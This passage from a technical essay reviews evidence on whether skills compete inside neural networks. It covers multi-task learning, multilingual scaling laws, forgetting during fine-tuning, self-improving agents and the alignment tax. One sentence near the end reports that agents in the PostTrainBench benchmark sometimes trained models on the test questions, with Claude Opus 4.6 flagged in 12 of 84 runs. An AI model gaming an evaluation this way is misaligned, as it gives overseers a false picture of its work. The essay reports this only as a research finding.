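One bad step may not matter, since later steps can make up for it. If training ends at a minimum of the summed loss, the two gradients cancel, so g1 = −g2. If both are zero, no small change to the parameters would noticeably improve either task. Otherwise they point in exactly opposite directions, and any small change that noticeably helps one task harms the other, so the network is on a tradeoff curve, at least for small changes.

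### Which vision tasks help each other

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues measured these effects with about four million indoor images. The five tasks were naming the object at each pixel, estimating its distance, estimating which way each surface faces, finding distinctive points, and finding edges. They trained a separate network on each of the 31 possible combinations of tasks.

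Joint training looked harmful when networks were matched by size, but not when they were matched by total computation. A small network of about 4 million parameters that learned all five tasks had a 19% worse total loss than five separate networks of the same size, which together used five times as much computation. The single network's total loss was 0.34% better than that of five smaller networks that together used the same amount of computation as it did.

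The researchers also compared networks trained on two tasks with pairs of networks half the size. Joint training made performance 1.15% worse on average in the small network and 13.54% better in a larger one with 16.5 million parameters. Much of the second average comes from a few very large gains in finding points and edges, the largest of them 89%. Across the 20 results, two for each of the ten task pairs, joint training helped in 11 cases in the small network and 12 in the large one, and the median gain was close to 1.4% in both. The larger network made some pairings far more beneficial but did not remove negative transfer.

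How well a pair of tasks worked together in the small network did not predict how well it worked in the large one (the correlation was 0.08). Similar tasks were not reliably good partners either. Across several experiments, adding surface-direction estimation helped the other task in 15 of the 16 networks that included it, but performance on surface direction itself usually got worse. These results make it hard to say in advance which skills must conflict, as a testable version of Hoel's principle requires. In the small-network experiment, when Standley and colleagues allowed one full-sized network per task, the best specialist for three of the five tasks was a network that had also learned two others.

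### Gradient surgery and the plain sum

If conflicting gradients cause negative transfer, a better training method might prevent it. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) argued that conflict does serious harm only when one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's and the loss curves sharply. Because of the curvature, a training step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than expected from the gradients.

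Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients together. In the example where task 1 got worse, g1 becomes (0.64, 0.48) and g2 becomes (0, 2.4). A step along their sum lowers the loss on task 1 by 0.64η and the loss on task 2 by 5.76η. The total improvement is 6.4η, the same as without PCGrad, but part of it is now on task 1.

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on a simulated robot arm that had to learn tasks such as pressing a button. One network trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of a set of fifty. A network trained on the plain sum learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples of experience for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty.

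Two studies from 2022 found that the plain sum had been badly tuned. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the robot experiments with standard techniques for stabilising training, such as storing more past experience and putting the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. The plain sum then did about as well as PCGrad on the ten tasks, and no special method did significantly better than it on the fifty. A run on fifty tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On a set of 40 face-labelling tasks, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum and no more accurate. Much of what had looked like a conflict between skills was therefore a side effect of poor training. However, the paper compared ways of training one network on all the tasks, so its results do not show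 that one network can match separate networks.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, mapped a tradeoff curve between two tasks. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. More French examples made the French translations better and the Chinese ones worse. For networks of the same size, PCGrad and several similar methods, which change how the gradients from each task are combined, all produced results on this curve and none beyond it.

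Increasing the number of parameters from 120 million to 187 million moved the whole curve, so that both languages could improve together. Training a larger network took no more time than using the special methods, which slow training by computing a gradient for each task. The 187-million-parameter network completed about 5.5 training steps per second, while the smallest network completed about 4.8 with one of the special methods.

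The tradeoff also disappeared in one case without an increase in size. Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. There was still a tradeoff between the two languages on the training examples, but on new sentences a single mixture gave the best results for both. Better scores on the Romanian training examples came partly from memorisation, which does not help with new sentences.

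### The curse of multilinguality

Languages are a natural test of whether a network can keep adding skills, because there are so many of them. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained networks of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages, then tested whether each network could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially for languages with little text available, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15 languages, performance fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this decline the "curse of multilinguality".

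Widening the network partly offset the loss in performance from adding languages. A model trained on 30 languages with layers of width 960 did as well as one trained on 7 languages with layers of width 768. A width of 1,152 was not enough for 100 languages, which Conneau and colleagues attributed to keeping the vocabulary at 150,000 word pieces regardless of the number of languages. Their final model, XLM-R, had a larger vocabulary and 550 million parameters. It covered 100 languages and was competitive with strong English-only models on English tests.

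An experiment at one network size can show that skills compete for a fixed capacity, but not how much more capacity would end the competition. The fall from 71.8% to 67.7% would look the same whether preventing it took a slightly larger network or one a thousand times larger. To find out, researchers train networks of many sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data.

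Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, did this for languages with 774 training runs, on networks of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a network with N parameters that learns K languages from D tokens of text in each, they found

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β.

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, which grows as more languages share the parameters. The last term is the loss due to limited data, which shrinks as languages are added because the network learns something about each language from text in the others. Doubling the number of languages raises the middle term by about 8% and lowers the last by about 3%.

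Setting the losses equal gives the resources needed to add languages without getting worse at the old ones. For four times as many languages, the network needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.84. Training four separate networks, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the compute and parameters. The single large network therefore takes slightly less compute to train and about a third of the memory, but it uses 1.4 times as much compute per sentence as one of the separate networks.

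Some languages gain far more than others from sharing a network. Longpre and colleagues trained networks of 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens each network needed to match a single-language network trained on 42 billion. If the second language had no effect, it would need twice as many, or 84 billion. On average, pairs that share a script needed about 2.23 times the single-language total and other pairs needed 2.39 times, so most of these languages interfered slightly with each other. The size of the network stayed fixed, so this fits the scaling law, in which competition for parameters outweighs shared learning unless the network grows. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan did help each other, and English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. Across all pairs, however, how much one language helped another did not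 predict how much it was helped in return.

### Text, speech and images in one network

Languages have a lot in common, so they may be an easy case. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, looked at kinds of data that seem further apart, including text, speech, images, computer code and descriptions of molecules. In more than 250 experiments, they trained networks on single kinds and on pairs. When a network with N parameters learns equal amounts of two kinds, with D tokens in total, its average loss is

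(average loss of two separate networks) − C + A / N^α + B / D^β,

with different constants for each pair. C is the most that the two kinds can gain from what they have in common. The last two terms are the harm from competition, which falls as the network and the data grow. When they add up to more than C, joint training does worse than separate training. When they add up to less, it does better.

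Suppose C is 0.10 and the competition terms are 0.08 and 0.06. The joint network's loss is then 0.04 higher than the average for separate networks. If a larger network halves the first competition term to 0.04, the two losses are equal, and any further growth makes the joint network's loss lower.

The formula predicted that a network trained on both speech and text would match separate networks with the least compute at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a network of 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate networks. The comparison was demanding because the separate networks had 30 billion parameters each.

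The result has two weaknesses as evidence that competition disappears with scale. First, the formula uses average loss, so a large gain in speech could hide a small decline in text. Second, as *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the break-even point exists because the formula treats C as a constant. If C is positive and the other terms shrink towards zero, joint training must eventually win, whatever the data. The 30-billion-parameter network confirmed the prediction for one pair, but other pairs may have much higher break-even points.

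Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured the effects separately for each kind of data, using 268 networks of up to 8.3 billion parameters. Interference turned out to be lopsided. Images strongly interfered with learning audio, but audio had almost no effect on learning text or images. Text and images interfered with each other. In their law, sharing a network has the same effect as making it smaller. If a fraction h of the training data is of one kind, the effective number of parameters for that kind is

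N × exp(c × (1 − h)),

where c is negative if the other data get in the way. With c = −0.5 and h = 0.5, for example, the network performs as if it had 78% of its parameters, and making it 28% larger would compensate. A separate term adjusts the effective amount of data in a similar way.

The researchers chose a formula in which growth always reduces the penalty, so the formula alone doesn't prove that it does. But it predicted the results of three further runs well, including one with 12.6 billion parameters. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the true value. The exception came from forgetting in a text network that they later trained mostly on images and audio.

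### Mixture-of-experts networks

Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts networks, a design common among leading developers. An ordinary network uses all of each layer's parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert will do. In Khandelwal and colleagues' networks, the router sent each token to 2 of 16 experts, and an additional expert processed every token. The largest network had 8.3 billion parameters but used about 2.6 billion for each token.

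Goldfeder and colleagues give routing as an example of internal specialisation and call it "a technological acknowledgment" that generality has limits. Their view has some support. One reason developers use routing is that it partly protects different kinds of data from interfering with each other. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), networks trained from scratch on text and images developed experts for each without being instructed to.

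The other reason developers use routing is to save computation. A network's ability depends partly on its total number of parameters, while the computation needed to run it depends on how many it uses for each token. Routing lets developers increase the total without increasing the number used per token. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a network with 13.5 billion parameters that uses 1.5 billion per token, about a ninth of the total. The saving is unrelated to conflicts between tasks and would be useful even in a network that learned only one subject.

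The experts are also less separate than the word suggests. In the 13.5-billion-parameter network, each token uses 16 of 256 experts. The designers reserved one expert for language and one for images, and the router chooses the other 14. The network did better at language when it saw images from the start than when the researchers added them after 60% of the training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the two kinds of data only interfered with each other.

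Routing is useful because pushing every token through the same parameters wastes computation and can cause interference. But a network that specialises internally still performs all the tasks, and its designers can add experts for new skills without taking any away from the old ones, although this requires more memory. The benefits of routing therefore don't support Goldfeder and colleagues' conclusion that generality is "intractable". An AI's capacity to improve itself depends on the ability of the whole system, however it divides the work inside.

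### Generalists against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that specialists outperform general systems. AlphaFold's success shows how good a specialist can be. To show that generality would have made it worse, someone would have to train a general network on the same protein data, with enough extra capacity for its other tasks, and find that it still performed worse than AlphaFold.

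A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such a shortfall is not inevitable. If a model's internal representation keeps every distinction needed to predict a mixture of tasks as well as possible, it also keeps every distinction needed for each task, so the generalist can match every specialist. Real networks fall short of that ideal, and the theorem does not establish how large a network would have to be to reach it.

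In many experiments where specialists outperform generalists, the specialists also have other advantages. In *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), small vision networks trained on data from the place where they would operate outperformed larger networks trained on internet images, while using a quarter of the computation per image. But the small networks had already seen the place, and each new location required training a new network. The result shows the value of relevant data but provides little evidence about whether learning other places would have made the specialist worse.

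*UniDex-ViTac* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It trained a simulated robot hand to handle ten objects, such as a can and a box of sugar. Ten specialists, one per object, each received 1,000 rounds of training, and a single network received the same total, 10,000 rounds, on all the objects together. The specialists succeeded about 94% of the time on average, while the joint network had reached only 56% by the end of its training. This is a large penalty for generality, although ten specialists have ten times as many parameters between them as one network of the same design.

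Part of that drop came from the training method. When the researchers instead trained a generalist on recordings of the specialists' successes, it reached 68.3%. This generalist lacked some of the information about the simulation's state that the specialists had used, because a real robot would not have it. The remaining gap of 26 percentage points therefore combines the effect of handling ten objects with the effect of having less information.

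Longpre and colleagues took a multilingual network of 2 billion parameters, trained it further on a single language, and compared it at equal compute with a network trained on that language from scratch. The multilingual network was usually better with less than about 144 billion tokens of training, and the network trained from scratch was usually better with more than about 283 billion. The comparison does not count the compute used to train the original multilingual network, but developers can reuse one such network for many languages. They do not explain why the network trained from scratch does better in longer training, so it is unclear whether a different training schedule would close the gap.

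Negative transfer can also occur when the gradients hardly conflict. *MoEMB* (2026) describes networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers for search. It compares generalists with networks trained only on classifying or only on retrieving images. The average conflict between tasks was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the paper attributes the generalists' performance losses mainly to a lack of total capacity. This is plausible, but the paper measured the conflict at only one point in training and could have missed larger conflicts earlier.

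Training one model on many tasks can also change the effect of making it larger. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in 26 Atari video games, with only about two hours of play from each. When each game had its own network, larger networks did better in some games and worse in others. When one network learned all 26, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved its predictions in every game. This does not show that the joint network beat the single-game networks at any given size.

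Robotics provides the most direct evidence on general self-improvement. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) started with a network that could already control a robot in a variety of tasks and let it practise many of them at once. Reinforcement learning improved the network's performance across these tasks and, with the right method, on tasks it had not practised. The gains on unpractised tasks depended on which tasks the network practised and on training the system to estimate how well its actions would turn out.

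## Experiments that train a finished model further, including on its own output

Joint training gives a network examples of every task throughout training. Developers more often train a finished model on something new, and a system that improved itself would do this repeatedly. This puts the model's old skills at greater risk, because nothing in the new data corrects damage to them.

The earlier example with two parameters shows the difference. The gradients of its two tasks, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), conflict, but a descent step using their sum lowers the loss on task 1 by 0.4η. A step using only task 2's gradient raises the loss on task 1 by 0.6η. Later steps can keep raising it because none of them uses task 1's gradient.

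Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described forgetting in neural networks in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference". If no method could prevent it, each round of self-improvement would damage the abilities gained in earlier rounds.

### Ways to protect old skills

Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and has finished training at (0, 0). The loss on its old task is x²/2, so only changes to x harm its performance there. The loss on a new task is (x + y − 1)²/2, which is zero whenever x and y add up to 1. Training on the new task alone changes both parameters equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The network now does the new task perfectly but the old one worse, although (0, 1) would have been perfect for both.

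The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. In this example, even a tiny share of old data eventually brings the network to (0, 1), the only point where both losses are zero. If the new task instead required x to be 1, the two tasks would conflict, and training with 1% old data would settle at x = 0.99 and preserve almost none of the old skill. So if a little replay is enough to prevent forgetting, learning the new skill probably did not require losing the old one.

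Another remedy is to penalise changes to the old model's parameters during training, but the penalty has to reflect what each parameter does. A penalty on distance alone would not help, because (0.5, 0.5) is already the closest point to (0, 0) that solves the new task. A penalty on changing x would lead to (0, 1). Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method, estimates how much each parameter matters to the old tasks and sets a larger penalty for changing those that matter more.

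A developer can also average the parameters of the old and new models. The average of (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.25), which keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new task and undoes three quarters of the damage to the old one. Real networks are less regular, so averaging may work less well. The developer can instead leave the old parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, which can be removed to restore the old model exactly.

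In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay language models need. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, computer code and mathematics exercises. For fine-tuning, they used 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text and replaced up to 5% of the training mix with the original web text. They measured forgetting by how much the loss on web text rose. Without replay, the smallest models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress. With 1% replay, the models forgot little and learned the new text about as well as without replay.

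Across 1,500 runs, the loss on web text closely followed the formula

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E.

Here D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of replayed text, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of new text. E is a small increase of about 0.05 caused by restarting training with larger steps than those at the end of pretraining. The middle term is the forgetting that replay can prevent. For mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from web text, B is about 9,100. Replaying 1% protects the model as much as giving it 92 times as many parameters and cuts the middle term to about 1/28. For Wikipedia, which resembles the web text, B is 287, and 1% replay halves the term.

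Replaying 1% of the old data would not have resolved a conflict like the one that required x to be 1, so most of this forgetting was a side effect of the training method. When new text was scarce, a little replay even improved the results on the new text, because it kept the model from memorising the few examples. However, the model could lose a rare skill with little change in its average loss on web text. Replay also requires the original data, which developers often do not publish with a model.

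### Whether mathematical training transfers

Many developers train language models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how this training affects other skills. It compares versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on the same mathematics questions in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Each score in the table is an average over four tests, in per cent.

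| Type of test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on all 12 tests, although it was trained only on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning made it worse on seven of them. Its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The model trained by reinforcement learning was also slightly better at mathematics, so the model could have gained its mathematical ability without these losses.

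Some of the changes probably have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. One test requires yes-or-no judgements on whether a text contains made-up information. The base model scored 35.7% and the fine-tuned model 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models probably often failed to answer in the expected form. Conversely, a base model can gain on many tests at once just by learning to do so.

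Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models that other teams had trained for reasoning. For each model, they divided its average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher on this index, across sizes and families. The index can exaggerate transfer when a model starts from a very low score, so the raw scores are a better guide. One version of Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on short solutions, scored 741 on the index for other reasoning, almost entirely because its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

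### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Before explaining this difference, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) confirmed it on other tasks in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot controller on picking up a can. They did not use replay or any penalty for moving away from the old model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best combinations of new and old skill. Old skills stayed almost level as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

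Reinforcement learning achieved better tradeoffs than the best results of supervised fine-tuning, so those results were not the network's limit. A researcher who had tried only supervised fine-tuning might have mistaken them for the network's tradeoff curve.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' answers to questions from the new task. If P(a) is the probability that the old model gives answer a, and Q(a) is the probability that the new model does, the divergence is

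sum over all answers of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

It is zero when the models behave identically, and large when the new model rarely gives answers that the old one often gave.

Suppose a model sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, even or odd. Shown a 4, the old model answers "4" with probability 60%, "8" with probability 20% and some odd digit with probability 20%. One new model answers "4" 74.25% of the time and "8" 24.75% of the time. Another answers "8" 98% of the time and "4" 1% of the time. Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence between the old and new models is about 0.43 for the one that kept the old proportions of "4" to "8" and about 2.74 for the one that switched to "8".

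Reinforcement learning tends to find the closer solution because it trains the model on its own current answers, which is called on-policy training. It makes the correct answers more likely, so the probabilities of "4" and "8" both rise, roughly in proportion. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers someone supplied, which might be "8" for every even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, on-policy training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect solution closest to the old model, though the proof measures closeness with P and Q swapped.

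They tested the explanation on a small network that had learned this digit task together with a clothes-recognition task. They then trained it further on digits alone, and the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. The size of the parameter change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. When they worked out the closest perfect set of digit labels and used it for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so what mattered was the choice of answers and not the use of rewards as such.

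Another team had suggested that reinforcement learning protects old skills because the model also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tried an on-policy method that ignores wrong answers, and the model forgot as little as it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they used a method that included wrong answers from a different model, the trained model forgot roughly as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning.

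Nobody has yet explained why greater divergence on the new task does more damage elsewhere, and the largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters. The result could still be very useful to a system that trains itself. Such a system could track the divergence while learning and change its training when the divergence grew too large, without testing thousands of old skills at every step.

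### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, one of the clearest examples of a model that changes its own parameters. SEAL reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it, and fine-tunes itself on the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. The researchers rewarded the lists that led to the best answers, so the model learned to write better training material for itself.

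A model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It scored 39.7% with its own lists, and 47.0% after two rounds of learning to write better ones, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages and let it update itself after each one, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. They had included nothing to prevent forgetting. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause, since the same model reached 43.8% accuracy when it learned 200 passages together. Each update was also a round of supervised fine-tuning, the method that led to the most forgetting in the other experiments. Zweiger and colleagues suggest lowering the reward for updates that harm performance on earlier tasks.

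Other loops train a model on its own solutions to problems. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) had three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write 50 solutions to each training problem. They then trained each model on its correct solutions, or on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and repeated the process. One model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 41.6% to 53.9% after five rounds. Gains usually levelled off after four or five rounds.

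As accuracy rose, the models' solutions became less varied, and they did worse on kinds of problem that differed from the training set. Wu and colleagues call this "self-improvement reversal". Random sampling can explain part of this. If a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by drawing a diagram 40% of the time, a random sample of its correct solutions will sometimes contain too few diagrams. A model trained on that sample then draws fewer, and over many rounds the method can disappear. Being good at algebra doesn't require losing the ability to use diagrams, and keeping a fixed share of each kind of solution in the training data would prevent the loss.

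### Better first answers and fewer solvable problems

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model in a similar way even when it preserves other skills. Yue, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

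Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 14 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 51% of the problems on average, and the trained model solves 50%. With 128 attempts, the base model nearly always solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

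Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, across several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' lead. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems at least one solution was sound. In programming, a wrong program rarely passes all the tests by chance.

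Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made a model more likely to use reasoning it already had but did not teach it new reasoning. This limit may have the same cause as the reduced forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Training a model only on its own answers keeps it close to the old model, but cannot reward a solution the model never produces. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what models could solve, but this kind of training also causes more forgetting.

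Later work disputes that the base model is a fixed limit. In 2025, Nvidia researchers reported that a model trained with ProRL, a method that trains for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, solved problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a well-chosen order can also take a model beyond its base. This is plausible if practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a harder one from almost zero to a level where the model sometimes succeeds and training can reward those successes.

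The narrowing matters most where an AI can make many attempts and check them, as it often can in mathematics and programming. A model trained repeatedly on its own successes could then run out of new ones. But a developer who uses extra storage to keep the base model can split the same number of attempts between it and the further-trained model. In the example, giving each model 64 attempts, instead of giving one model 128, solves the first problem almost always and the second about 96% of the time.

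### Agents that improve their own code

An AI can also improve the software around a language model without changing the model's parameters. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that does this. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's theoretical program, but it tests each change instead of proving that it will help. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive and has them rewrite their own code. It adds the new agents that work to the archive and discards the rest. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements also helped when the agent used a different language model, and changes chosen for their results in Python worked in other programming languages too.

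Because the language model stays the same, it cannot forget anything. A change to the code can still do harm, for instance if a new editing tool works well on long files but poorly on short ones. But the system can undo the change exactly, or keep both tools and choose between them. The archive also preserves agents that score lower now but may lead to better ones. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, explicitly guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

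The original system used fixed rules for choosing agents from the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes, with gains in more than one field. All of these agents still depend on a language model that someone has to train.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI agent can do that training. The agent receives a small base model, one test to improve it on, and ten hours on a single high-end chip. It has to find data, choose a training method and run the training without help. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and medical advice.

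In March 2026 the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had released. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without training them, raised their average to 18.1%.

Agents did best on function calling, which has clear right answers. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on the function-calling test, while Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google had built a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test. They expect the agent's model to be less general. The benchmark did not test each model's other skills, so it does not show whether those skills declined or failed to improve.

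The overall result favours specialisation less. The agents trained a separate model for each test, while each developer's score came from one general model that took all seven. If being general greatly reduced a model's performance on each test, the specialists should have won more often. The comparison is uneven because the developers had expert teams and thousands of hours of chip time, but it suggests that the agents' lack of skill and time mattered more than any performance lost by being general.

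The gap has since narrowed. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents on individual base models. On one base model, the version trained by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, while the developer's version averaged 44.8%. The agent's version scored higher on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). Researchers have also begun training models to get better at improving other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks for this, so that a model can learn from its own attempts.

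### Testing each change

Improving a single score is easier than improving a general model. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that improving many measures at once is a very different skill from improving one, and that most of the difficulty in this stage of training is gaining the last few per cent without ruining the model's performance on other tasks. The essay gives this as one reason to doubt a fast takeoff.

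An example with invented numbers shows how avoiding harm gets harder as the number of skills grows. Suppose a system can produce many different changes that each improve its programming skill, and each change has an independent 5% chance of harming any other given skill. The chance that a change harms none of 20 other skills is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 100 skills it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a system that accepted every change would harm at least one of them almost every time.

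If the AI tests each change and keeps only the harmless ones, it needs about 3 candidates on average to protect 20 skills and about 169 to protect 100. Testing thus replaces the tradeoff with a search for a harmless change. In PostTrainBench, ten hours of chip time cost up to about $30, so training 169 candidates at that scale would cost up to about $5,000, and the runs could all happen at the same time. The cost could be enormous for a large model, but small models can help rule out bad candidates. Bethune and colleagues used models of up to 334 million parameters to predict the loss on web text after fine-tuning in models up to four times as large, with an average error of 0.83%.

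With 1,000 independent skills, no realistic number of candidates would be enough, but real skills are not independent. If the 100 skills form ten groups, and the skills within each group always rise or fall together, a change is harmless with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and fewer than two candidates are needed on average. Huan and colleagues' results show this kind of clustering. One way of training on mathematics lowered seven of 12 scores and another lowered none, which would be extremely unlikely if each score had an independent 5% chance of falling.

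Many losses are also repairable, so the system need not discard every harmful change. If a little replay could repair nine losses out of ten, the chance of lasting harm to each skill would fall from 5% to 0.5%. With 100 independent skills, about 61% of changes would then be acceptable. *STABLE* (2025) combines testing with repair by adding a gate to SEAL that checks each update for forgetting and either rejects a harmful update or scales it down.

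False alarms also make the search harder. If each of 100 tests wrongly reports a loss 1% of the time, a harmless change passes all of them only 37% of the time. Damage to a skill that has no test can go unnoticed. If each accepted change has a 5% chance of harming such a skill, the skill has only about an 8% chance of surviving 50 changes undamaged. A system that has to pass tests may also cheat. In PostTrainBench, agents sometimes trained their models on the test questions, and the agent with the best average, Claude Opus 4.6, was flagged for this in 12 of its 84 runs.

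The search also works only if harmless versions of a change exist. If a gain in one skill required a loss in another, as with the two date tests, the system would reject every candidate. Before concluding that the loss was unavoidable, it would have to try replay, on-policy training and a larger network.

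## Measurements of the alignment tax

Developers train almost every language model they release to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and refuse harmful requests. Like any further training of a finished model, this alignment training can damage skills the model already has. An AI that built its own successors would probably have to repeat this training in every generation, so a large and unavoidable loss of skill would slow its self-improvement.

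Researchers use the term "alignment tax" in two senses. In the broader one, which Paul Christiano described in a 2019 talk, it covers everything extra that it takes to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, such as money, time or lost performance. In the narrower one, it is the capability that a model loses through alignment training. The two can differ a great deal. OpenAI needed less than 2% as much computing power to align its largest InstructGPT model as it had used to pretrain GPT-3, but alignment still made the model worse at some tasks. Experiments usually measure the narrower kind of tax, and the term has that meaning from here on:

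alignment tax = C(reference model) − C(aligned model).

The reference model is the model before alignment training, and C is the average score on tests unrelated to alignment. A negative result means the model gained capability, which researchers call an alignment bonus.

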